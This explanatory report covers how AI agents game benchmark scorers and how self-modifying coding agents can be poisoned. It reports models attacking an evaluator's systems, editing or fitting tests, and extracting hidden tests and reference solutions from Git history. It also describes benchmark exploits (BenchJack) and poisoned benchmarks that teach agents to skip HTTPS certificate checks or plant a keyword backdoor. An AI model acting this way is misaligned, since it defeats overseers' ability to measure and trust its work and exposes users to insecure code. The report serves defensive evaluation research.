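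In AISI's most striking case, the evaluators had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The evaluators were at fault for the impossible task, but nothing in it gave the model permission to attack their systems.

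The right fix depends on why the model broke the rules. Clearer rules can correct a misunderstanding, but a model that ignores the rules will stop only when the harness no longer lets cheating succeed.

### Where the scorers ran

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could exploit the scoring of eight widely used agent benchmarks. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It reached about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

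A follow-up paper by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, extends the audit to ten benchmarks and explains the flaws. The team's tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to map a benchmark's scoring process, search it for weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

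The most common serious flaws were that the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or that the scorer relied on output the agent could influence. These flaws are easy to overlook, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Its harness restores the original test files before scoring, so although CAISI found several models editing the tests, the edits never helped them. But the harness doesn't remove new files the agent has added, and the testing program automatically loads a certain kind of configuration file. Wang and colleagues used a nine-line file of this kind to change every reported result to a pass without altering the tests.

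Other benchmarks had different weaknesses, and a separate machine would not have fixed them all:

| Benchmark | Weakness | Would a separate machine for the scorer help? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The testing program loads files from the agent's submission | Only if the program that reports results stays separate from the submission |
| FrontierSWE | The agent can write to the folder where the scorer leaves its result | Yes |
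| AgentBench | The scorer runs part of the agent's answer as code | No, the code runs wherever the scorer is |
| WebArena | Some answers pass if they merely contain the right word or number | No |
| NetArena | One set of answers is in a public code repository | No |

The audit shows that an agent could get these scores without any relevant ability, but not that the published scores are false, since the researchers set out to cheat and most agents are trying to do the task. In CAISI's review of SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that merely fitted the tests, and CAISI found no such cases for the four other models it checked. Those models are old now, and the rate has sometimes been much higher. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers from official solutions it found in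 the project's version history.

### Moving the scorer out of reach

The most important repair is to score the work after the run, in a process that the agent has never been able to touch. Copying the agent's files to a clean machine is only part of this. The harmful configuration file on SWE-bench Verified was part of the submission, so a harness would copy it along with everything else. The submitted program also has to be separate from the scorer while the tests are running:

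```
1. stop the agent and every program it started
2. copy out only the files that the task asked for
3. run the submitted program in its own process on a clean machine
4. send its answers to the scorer as plain text or numbers
5. compare and time them with code the program cannot reach
```

This arrangement would have defeated all four of o3's tricks. The correct answer would not have been in the program's memory, and an outside clock would have run until the answer arrived. o3 could not have changed what "equal" means by returning a plain number, and it could not have replaced an evaluation function in another process. For the invoice-date function, the scorer would send the text "03/04/2026" to the function's process and compare the text it returned with the known date.

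Converting existing tests to this form takes work, because most unit tests call a project's functions directly and therefore share a process with them. The separation also has to withstand an attack. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Even a perfectly isolated scorer will accept a function with special cases for the tested inputs.

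Hidden tests address that last problem. CAISI recommends adding tests with different values from the ones the agent can see. But the tests have to remain hidden throughout the run. On one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A harness that scores intermediate submissions should therefore use different tests for the final score, and should not run the intermediate ones anywhere the final tests are stored.

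Hidden tests can also be unfair. If the task never mentions that the invoices are British, an agent that fails a hidden test on 03/04/2026 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Wang and colleagues provide a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers. One item is to run an agent that does nothing, since any task on which it earns points has a faulty scorer. Another is to count crashed tasks in the total, because leaving them out can raise a score without any improvement in the code, as happened with the invoice function. These checks are easy, but an agent that does nothing won't reveal a flaw that takes some effort to exploit.

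The same researchers also tested how well benchmarks can be repaired. A coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack found, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again, only four benchmarks had become substantially harder to exploit. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit, because no small patch could separate the agent from the scorer.

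The four better-designed benchmarks improved with further rounds of attack and repair. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. But a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploits, and because the attacker and the defender were both versions of Claude Code, they may have overlooked the same flaws.

Evaluators therefore still need to review suspicious runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating among roughly 1,000 runs per evaluation, and several people check each flagged run before deciding on its score. CAISI found that automated reviewers work better when they can compare a run with the intended solution, and it combines the judgements of several models to reduce errors. The whole process at METR usually takes at least one to two weeks. AISI warns that outside evaluators may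 be pressured to work faster than careful checking allows.

Review can also do harm if developers train models on its results. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using each detected case to fix the scoring function instead of punishing the model. Evaluators would then have to rerun earlier models with the repaired scorer, because scores from before and after the fix aren't comparable.

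## An agent that rewrites its policy and its tests together: the Atari experiment

People wrote the scorers that o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol got around. An agent that also writes its own tests can get a high score without attacking anything, because the tests may be too easy or may contain the same mistake as its code. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues measured how much such a score can differ from real performance. In their July 2026 experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote a game-playing program and its tests, while the researchers measured how well the program played, using evaluations the model couldn't see.

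The model edits two files: `policy.py`, a program that chooses every move in an Atari game, and `tests.py`, which scores that program from 0 to 1. Each run starts with a weak program and a first set of tests, and lasts ten rounds. In each round, the model reads the two files and the latest test results, then submits new versions of both files. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights never change, so any progress has to be in the files.

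The researchers measured the true score by running the final program for 30 complete games and averaging the points. They also altered the games in ways the model could not observe. For example, "sticky actions" sometimes make the game repeat the previous move instead of making the new one. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the agent's own score and this hidden measurement the verifier-deployment gap.

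### High self-scores and poor play

Seven models each wrote programs for five games. In all 35 cases the self-score ended at 0.70 or more, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than a program that chooses moves at random:

| Game | Random play | Human reference | Best of the seven programs | Programs worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 |
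| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 310 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 110 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 1,572 | 2 |

The Pong results are less damning than they look, because random play also scores close to the minimum of −21 (a game ends when one side has 21 points). Those six programs were useless, but only 0.3 points worse than random. The other nine cases are clearer. For example, GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, wrote a Seaquest program that scored no points and gave it a perfect self-score of 1.00.

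The hidden changes to the games account for some of the gap, because a test can be sound for the ordinary game and still overstate how well a program copes with sticky actions. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that models write bad tests than it appears from the headline numbers. But users also run software in conditions its tests never covered, so the gap matters to them whatever its cause.

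All of this can happen without the model cheating. For example, a Breakout program can pass every test that checks whether its paddle moves towards the ball and still lose because the paddle arrives too late.

### Finding a good program and then overwriting it

A low final score can mean that the model never found a good program, or that it found one and later replaced it with something worse. The first problem requires better ideas or more attempts, and the second requires a reason for the model to keep the good program.

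In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout. A developer watching only the pass rate could not have known that the true score had fallen by more than half, or that it had recovered.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage good programs, while stronger models are more stable but still misjudge how well their programs will do. Their figures only partly support this. In a comparison of four models on Breakout, GPT-5.5's unprotected program peaked at 17.0 and finished at 7.5.

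Newer models also lose useful material when they rewrite their own instructions, especially information they couldn't have produced themselves. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote the rules for an airline's and a retailer's customer-service agents thirty times without feedback. The rules drifted towards what the model would have written from scratch. It kept 87% of the rules that appeared in all of its from-scratch versions, but only 66% of the rules it would not have come up with itself. When the researchers restored the lost rules that the model would not have come up with, the agent passed 37.8% of its tasks. Restoring the other lost rules left it at 19.5%.

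### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' remedy is a fixed evaluation that the agent can neither edit nor see. They call the procedure SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent goes on writing tests and using them to find bugs, but those tests no longer decide which version survives. In each round, the harness does this:

```
b = audit score of the current program
c = audit score of the new program
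slack = the larger of (a fixed minimum) and (a fixed fraction of |b|)

if c >= b - slack:   keep the new program and its tests
else:                restore the current program and its tests

tell the agent only "accept" or "reject"
```

The audit plays both programs on a set of hidden game instances, several times each, and averages the scores. These instances are separate from the ones the agent trains on and from those used for the final measurement of true performance, which never affects a decision. If the researchers had used the same games for the audit and the final measurement, the selection could have favoured programs that happened to suit those games, and the final score would have been too high.

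Comparing the new program with the current one is important. Guo and colleagues also tried requiring each program to beat a trivial one, but a bad rewrite of a good program can easily do that. Another rule let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, although an agent can still add demanding tests of situations that rarely arise in play. With either rule, four of the six models did worse at Breakout than with no protection.

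The harness allows some slack because game scores vary from one attempt to the next, and without it the harness would reject many programs that are just as good as the current one. If the fraction is 5% and the current program scores 14.0, the slack is 0.7 and the harness accepts any score from 13.3 upwards. But each accepted program becomes the new standard, so small drops can accumulate. After ten successive drops of 5%, the score would be 14.0 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 8.4, even though every program passed. A harness could prevent this by also comparing each new program with the best earlier one.

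The agent receives a single bit of feedback, accept or reject, so that it can't optimize for the audit score. The idea predates AI agents. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposed that scientists who test hypotheses on reserved data should learn only whether each hypothesis passed.

After a rejection, the harness restores the program and tests together from a stored copy. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) found that storing a copy matters when they undid changes to a customer-service agent's prompt. Restoring the saved prompt returned the agent to its earlier behaviour, within the normal variation between runs, but generating a new edit to undo the change did not. While the changes were live, they had also altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, which no rollback could repair. Guo and colleagues avoid this damage whenever their audit catches the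 problem, because they run it before a program goes into use.

### Breakout with and without the audit

With the sealed audit, all six models in the main Breakout comparison finished with a higher average score than without protection. Each figure is the average of three runs:

| Model | No protection | Rollback using the agent's own tests | Sealed audit | Same audit, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
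| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

With the audit, Gemini-3-Flash improved from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of the human reference. Its runs varied so little that the worst one with the audit must have beaten the best one without it. Doubao's average of 35.1 is much less certain, because its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

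The last column comes from an experiment in which the harness gave the agent the audit's scores after each rejection. Five of the six models did worse with this extra information, and none did better. The largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, was Doubao's, so it may partly be luck. Still, GPT-5.5 also lost most of its gain.

The audit also helped with other games. In 12 comparisons on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the final score rose in nine, stayed the same in two and fell slightly in one. Both ties were on Pong, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 finished at −21 with or without the audit because neither had written a good program for it to protect.

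### How much does rollback achieve by itself?

The main Breakout comparison has a weakness that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It didn't give every method the same number of proposals, so some of the audit's advantage could have come from extra attempts. They therefore ran a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, using four models:

| Average over four models | No protection | Rollback using the agent's own tests | Sealed audit |
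|---|---|---|---|
| Final true score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss from the best score reached | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Proposals rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

Rollback with tests the agent wrote itself achieved about four-fifths of the sealed audit's improvement. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did slightly better than the sealed audit, at 16.4 against 16.2. All three methods reached similar peaks, with averages between 14 and 16, so they differed mainly in whether the agent kept its best program.

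This result weakens the case that the audit is essential. A stored copy and a rule for returning to it may provide most of the benefit, even if the rule relies on the agent's own tests. But scores for rollback with the agent's own tests differed widely between the two experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the main comparison and 19.9 in the smaller one, while MiniMax-M2.7 scored 12.8 and 1.6. These differences are so large that neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of what the audit adds to rollback.

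A developer can easily make rollback possible by keeping every version. The audit is still worth having, because if every saved version gets 1.00 on the agent's own score, the developer can't use that score to find the best one.

### A limit on evidence the agent can see

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that relies only on what the agent can see, including its tests, their results and its own reports. Such a rule can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a new program that is at least as good as the old one, or accept one that is worse. Write P_good for the probabilities of the different kinds of visible evidence when the new program is at least as good, and P_bad for the probabilities when it is worse. Then:

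```
false rejection rate    α = 1 - P_good(accept)
false acceptance rate   β = P_bad(accept)

α + β  =  1 - [P_good(accept) - P_bad(accept)]
      >=  1 - TV
```

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities for any one event. "The evidence leads to acceptance" is an event, so the bracket can't be larger than TV. A rule that sometimes decides at random is an average of fixed rules, so the same limit applies.

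Suppose the agent's tests are the only evidence, and good programs pass them 95% of the time while worse programs pass 75% of the time. The distance is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, and at least one must be 0.4 or higher. Accepting every program that passes means rejecting 5% of good programs and accepting 75% of worse ones. These rates add up to 0.8, the lowest total possible with these test results. If half of all proposals make the program worse, 44% of the accepted ones do too.

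The limit depends entirely on the distance. If good and bad programs pass equally often, the distance is zero and the test results don't help tell them apart. If bad programs nearly always fail, the agent's own tests are enough. The limit therefore doesn't prove that self-authored tests are useless, and the smaller Breakout comparison suggests that they contained useful information.

The same bound applies to a sealed audit. The audit's results reduce errors only if they separate good programs from bad ones better than the visible evidence does, so sealing the audit is not enough by itself.

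### An audit score that rose while performance fell

The audit made a mistake of this kind in a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harness accepted the first two of 21 programs. From the first to the second, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The harness rejected the other 19 programs, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit. The run finished at 13.8, not far above the unprotected run's 12.2, although its first program was much better.

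The mistake showed up only in the researchers' separate measurement. The audit score had risen, so a rule with less slack would have accepted the program too. Guo and colleagues describe the audit as a proxy based on a limited number of games. More games would reduce the effect of luck, but would not help if the audit's games differed from the final ones in a way that favoured the second program.

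Atari games are a fairly easy case, because the game doesn't change in response to the program that plays it. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed outside evaluation to choose new strategies for a simplified form of poker. Of the apparent improvements, 2.5% made the player worse when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight. No one had tampered with the evaluation, but it measured play against opponents who had not yet adapted.

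### What one bit per round gives away

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026), Lu objected that hiding an audit isn't enough if the harness reuses it in every round. Each "accept" or "reject" reveals something about the audit that the agent can use when writing the next version. Lu argues that a reused audit needs its own statistical justification, which Guo and colleagues' procedure does not provide.

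Lu gives an extreme example that also works with invoices. Suppose the hidden audit is a single invoice in one of eight date formats, and each function the agent submits can read only one format. A function chosen in advance has a one in eight chance of passing. But an agent that tries a different format after each rejection is certain to pass within eight attempts, without ever seeing the invoice. If the harness drew a new invoice at random for each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts would be 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. In both cases, an accepted function fails on seven of the eight formats.

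A larger audit is harder to pass by elimination, but its replies still give the agent information about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit the resulting risk by counting the bits released. Suppose the audit has a probability p of wrongly passing any bad program chosen without information from the audit. If the harness has released k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of replies the agent could have received. Each sequence leads to one next program, once the agent's other inputs and random choices are fixed. The chance that the audit would wrongly pass any of these programs, including the one the agent actually writes, is therefore at most 2ᵏ × p.

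In a ten-round run, the harness releases nine bits before the last decision, which allows 2⁹ = 512 sequences. If p is one in 10,000, the bound on a wrong pass in that round is 5.1%. In the 21-program run, the harness had released 20 bits before the last decision, which allows 1,048,576 sequences. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The remedy is a larger audit. Suppose each game instance gives a score from 0 to 1, and the harness must keep the chance that the average overstates a program's true score by more than 0.1 below 5%. A standard inequality for averages, due to Hoeffding, then gives the number of instances:

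```
n = (k × ln 2  +  ln 20) / (2 × 0.1²)
```

| Decision | Bits already released | Possible sequences of replies | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| 10th | 9 | 512 | 462 |
| 21st | 20 | 1,048,576 | 843 |

The number of sequences doubles with every bit, but the audit needs only about 35 more instances for each one, which is why one-bit feedback is useful. If the harness revealed each score to two decimal places, there would be 101 possible replies per round instead of two, and the 21st decision would need about 4,770 instances.

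These worst-case figures don't show that any of the Atari agents exploited the audit. The mistake in the 21-program run must have another explanation, because the harness had released only one bit before accepting the second program. A developer can use the count to work out how large an audit must be to rule out this kind of error, whatever the agent does with the replies.

### Acceptance rules that allow for reuse

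Two groups have since built acceptance rules that take reuse into account. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the agent only the decisions, as Guo and colleagues do, but require statistical evidence that the new version is better. They divide a fixed error allowance, such as 5%, among all the sequences of decisions that could occur, so the standard of proof rises as the run goes on.

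Their test for pass/fail tasks uses only the tasks on which the old and new versions get different results. If the two versions are equally good, the new one has a 50% chance of winning each of these tasks. Suppose the agent makes one proposal per round, and half of the 5% allowance goes to this test. A new version that wins every such task then needs eight wins to pass in the first round, and 26 in round 21 if two proposals have been accepted by then.

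Sun and colleagues tried this over 200 rounds on a system that improves a program for classifying forest types. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the usual rules failed to improve performance on separate data, compared with none of those accepted under their stricter rule. But with an audit of 2,000 examples, accepting the best-scoring change improved the final system by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for the stricter rule. The bad changes did little lasting harm in that experiment because later improvements made up for them.

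In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) allow a small loss, as Guo and colleagues do, and limit the expected share of accepted changes that lose more than that. In experiments with two models and three benchmarks, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a rule that simply picks the higher score were not improvements, compared with 2.78% under their rule. The average final gain was again similar, at 24.8 points against 23.6. Their guarantee also depends on a correction for reuse that the developer has to choose, and they don't yet know how to estimate the right value from data.

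A strict rule may therefore help little if a team cares only about the final version. Teams that deploy every accepted version have more reason to use one, because each bad version affects real tasks until the next one replaces it.

Lu's alternative is to use fresh test cases in every round, so that reuse can't leak information about them. This suits Atari, where the harness can easily generate new games, but it is less attractive when test cases are scarce. Suppose the company with the date function has 2,000 old invoices with known dates, expects ten rounds, and wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a function that is no better than the current one. If it uses 200 fresh invoices per round, Lu's formula requires a new function to read 23 percentage points more of them correctly than the current one. If it instead reuses all 2,000, releases only one bit per round, and allows for every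 possible sequence of replies, the same formula requires a lead of about 10 points.

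## Poisoned benchmarks and flaws that persist across agent generations

Developers of self-modifying coding agents take many of their test cases from public benchmarks, and use those benchmarks to judge which changes are improvements. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) points out that the progress of such systems depends partly on how well people measure improvement. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno tested whether an attacker who supplies the benchmark could use it to plant a security flaw in a self-modifying agent, much as Thompson had planted one in a compiler.

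Roesner and Kohno assume an attacker who controls the benchmark's tasks, tests and scoring but can't touch the agent's files, the harness or the model. The agent is clean at the start. The attacker could publish a new benchmark or distribute an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack succeeds if the agent later writes insecure code for ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark. As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody yet uses the systems they attacked to write production code.

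### From a failed download to a standing instruction

Their most successful example concerns HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. When a program connects to a site over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate, and the program checks that a trusted authority signed it. Without this check, someone who controls part of the network can pose as the server and read or change all the traffic on the connection. Programmers sometimes turn the check off for a good reason, such as reaching an internal test server that has a self-signed certificate.

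In each of the poisoned benchmark's five tasks, the agent writes a function that fetches data over HTTPS. All the test servers use self-signed certificates, so the function can pass only if it skips the certificate check. The clean version has the same tasks, but its servers have trusted certificates.

The flaw reaches later work in several steps:

```
1. the agent writes a safe function, which fails with a certificate error
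2. the harness saves the attempt and the error in a transcript
3. the agent reads the transcript and looks for a way to improve itself
4. it adds a tool or an instruction for skipping the certificate check
5. the new version passes the tests, so the system favours it
6. a user asks the new version for ordinary code, and it skips the check
```

Skipping the check was right for the benchmark's own servers, but in step 4 the agent mistakenly turns this local workaround into a rule for all HTTPS connections. Suppose the agent later writes a program that downloads invoices from a supplier's website. The supplier's certificate is valid, so the program works with or without the check and passes the usual tests. But without the check, it will also accept invoices from someone impersonating the supplier.

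### SICA and Hyperagents

Roesner and Kohno attacked the Darwin Gödel Machine and two related systems, SICA and Hyperagents. All three leave the model unchanged and improve the scaffold.

SICA comes from Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. In each round, the best agent so far edits its own code to produce the next one. In a 15-round run that cost about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. SICA uses this formula to decide which agent is best:

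```
utility = 0.5  × benchmark score
        + 0.25 × (1 - cost / $10)
        + 0.25 × (1 - time / 300 seconds)
```

The formula counts cost and time only up to those limits, and it halves the result if time runs out. It does not measure security, so an insecure habit that raises the benchmark score counts as an improvement.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each agent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a long, fixed prompt to propose improvements, whereas the meta agent in Hyperagents starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. On the Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

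In Hyperagents, the agent cannot edit the evaluator, task data or model. Zhang and colleagues keep these fixed partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. But the poisoning attack doesn't require the agent to change any of them, because the benchmark is harmful from the start. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that their system will faithfully optimise for a benchmark with bad incentives.

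### What the evolved agents wrote

After each run, Roesner and Kohno gave the resulting agent 10 ordinary tasks that involved fetching data from public addresses with valid certificates. The agent solved each task three times, which made 30 solutions per run:

| System | Model | Scores on the poisoned benchmark | Insecure solutions after poisoned runs | Insecure solutions after clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
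| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 and 1.0 | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 of 30 | not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 and 1.0 | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 (one run) | 30 of 30 | not tested |
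| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 30 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |

In SICA and Hyperagents, the flaw was a written instruction. It appeared within three generations in the runs for which Roesner and Kohno give the timing. One SICA agent's instruction, to use the insecure setting for self-signed certificates, sounds reasonable, but the agent also used that setting for a public site with a valid certificate, explaining that self-signed certificates required it.

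Every agent that wrote insecure code had a perfect benchmark score, while the agents that stayed safe scored between 0.2 and 0.6. Anyone who chose an agent by its score would have picked an insecure one. Hiding the benchmark from the agent, as Guo and colleagues did with their sealed audit, would not help if the hidden tests also rewarded the flaw.

There were only two runs. All 30 solutions in a run come from the same agent, so 30 insecure solutions out of 30 show that this agent is consistently insecure, but give little evidence of how often the attack produces an insecure agent. Even if the attack worked in only 22% of runs, it would have about a 5% chance of working in both (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Roesner and Kohno also chose the certificate flaw after trying five kinds, and their benchmark contained only poisoned tasks. A few poisoned tasks among hundreds of honest ones would be harder to notice,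 but it is not known whether they would have any effect.

### Why the Darwin Gödel Machine resisted

The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine withstood the attack. Its prompt for proposing improvements is written to focus the model on general coding ability instead of fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary tests, the model proposed better workflows, such as new ways to edit files, but never the code-writing tools that the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore removed that guidance and encouraged the system to build tools that write reusable code, changes that an attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have made.

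Even with the changed prompt, the attack worked on only one of three models. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that skipped the certificate check by default, but never used it on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet 4.5 tried to fix the certificate errors safely, for example by searching for certificates from trusted authorities. Qwen3.5-397B built insecure tools in both runs and used them in 59 of its 60 solutions.

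The system's creators seem to have written the original prompt to keep agents from specialising too much in the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno believe its security value was accidental. They can't say exactly how much the prompt mattered compared with SICA and Hyperagents, because they didn't test every model on every system.

Sonnet 4.5 did run on all three scaffolds. It resisted on the Darwin Gödel Machine, even with the changed prompt, but wrote insecure code on the other two. So a developer can't assume a model that behaved securely in one scaffold will do so in another. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

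### Other tasks and other flaws

The flaw also appeared in tasks that didn't resemble the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno gave the contaminated agents five tasks in which the network connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. The Hyperagents agents skipped the certificate check in all 15 solutions. The SICA agents that used Qwen skipped it in 13 or 14 when the description mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 or 11 when the only clue was the web address. The original agents didn't skip the check in any of their solutions.

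Two other flaws spread less evenly across the three systems. In the first, agents stopped checking the signature on JSON Web Tokens, which many websites use to confirm who a user is. This happened in 43 of 48 solutions with the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA. The second was an unsafe way of loading configuration files, which can let a malicious file run code. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine used it in all 30 solutions. The other two systems used a less dangerous setting instead, Hyperagents in 23 of 30 solutions and SICA in 9.

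Roesner and Kohno also tried something closer to Thompson's secret password, a hidden branch that returns all of a program's records when a request contains a certain keyword. This mostly failed, since SICA and Hyperagents did not adopt the backdoor within four generations. However, one run of the modified Darwin Gödel Machine led to the backdoor in 12 of 30 ordinary solutions.

The models tended to treat the backdoor as peculiar to one program, whereas code that skips a certificate check is common in legitimate software too. In these experiments, the attack was better at spreading common insecure coding practices than at planting a backdoor the attacker had chosen. An attacker who knows about such a practice can still exploit it by looking for it in any program the agent has written.

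### The answer key in the repository history

While preparing the Hyperagents experiment, Roesner and Kohno found that the agents could access the answers to their tasks. Each Polyglot-style task came as a Git repository, a folder that stores the history of its files. The harness had reset the folder to a version with only the task description and an unfinished function, but the history still contained a later version with the hidden tests and a reference solution. In some preliminary runs, Sonnet 4.5 used ordinary Git commands to recover both.

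The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. Roesner and Kohno fixed it in both systems by removing the history from the agent's container, and the creators of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and the fix. Before the fix, Sonnet was more vulnerable to poisoning because it was good at searching the history, where it found an insecure reference solution.

The leak also casts some doubt on the original systems' Polyglot scores, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on tasks from outside its main run, which had seemed to rule out memorised answers. Roesner and Kohno note that the older models in the original Hyperagents experiment may not have exploited the leak. Zhang and colleagues have released all their Hyperagents logs, so outsiders can search them for commands that read the later version.

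### More generations do not remove the flaw

To see whether the flaw would persist as Thompson's backdoor did, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it go on improving itself with a different benchmark. SICA ran for four more generations, Hyperagents for five and the modified Darwin Gödel Machine for about ten. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 at the end:

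| Benchmark used for the extra generations | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark built to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version made almost no difference. When the servers have trusted certificates, code passes whether or not it checks them, so the agent has no reason to delete the bad instruction.

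The failure of the general security benchmark is more surprising. CWEval tests whether code works and is secure, and Roesner and Kohno added a task on certificate checking. In that task, the program receives the web address only when it runs, so the agent sees neither the word "HTTPS" nor an address that starts with it. Without this cue, the agent wrote safe code about half the time and often passed. The ordinary tasks contained the cue, and the agent skipped the check in those. A security test can evidently miss the kind of flaw it covers if its wording doesn't trigger the flaw.

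Only the last benchmark helped, and Roesner and Kohno had designed it with full knowledge of the poison. Its tasks resembled the poisoned ones but penalised skipping the check. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version, under which the agent skips the check only if a task explicitly involves self-signed certificates. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, safe tool but left the insecure one in place and used it in 8 of 30 solutions.

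SICA's result of 0 out of 30 does not prove the agent is safe. An agent that skipped the check 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing 30 safe solutions in a row (0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06). The instruction in its files could also affect tasks that Roesner and Kohno did not try.

If the developer has kept the original agent, a simpler remedy is to start again from it with a trustworthy benchmark. In all the runs that began with the original agent and a clean benchmark, the final agent wrote only safe code. Starting again discards every improvement made since then, but the developer doesn't have to know what the flaw was.

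### Reviews by other models

SICA had a safeguard that might have stopped the attack. Three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, examine every proposed change before it takes effect. In the runs with Qwen, all three reviewers endorsed skipping the certificate check in every case. They raised objections about complexity and testing, but none about security.

In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent editing the code called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The committee asked only for simpler guidance, and the rule survived despite the warning because skipping the check was what passed the benchmark.

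Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen, and instructed it to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change on the grounds that the rule applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. The resulting agent wrote insecure code for half of the ordinary tasks. In the next generation, the reviewer blocked the change because it sacrificed security for a better score, and the solutions that followed were all safe.

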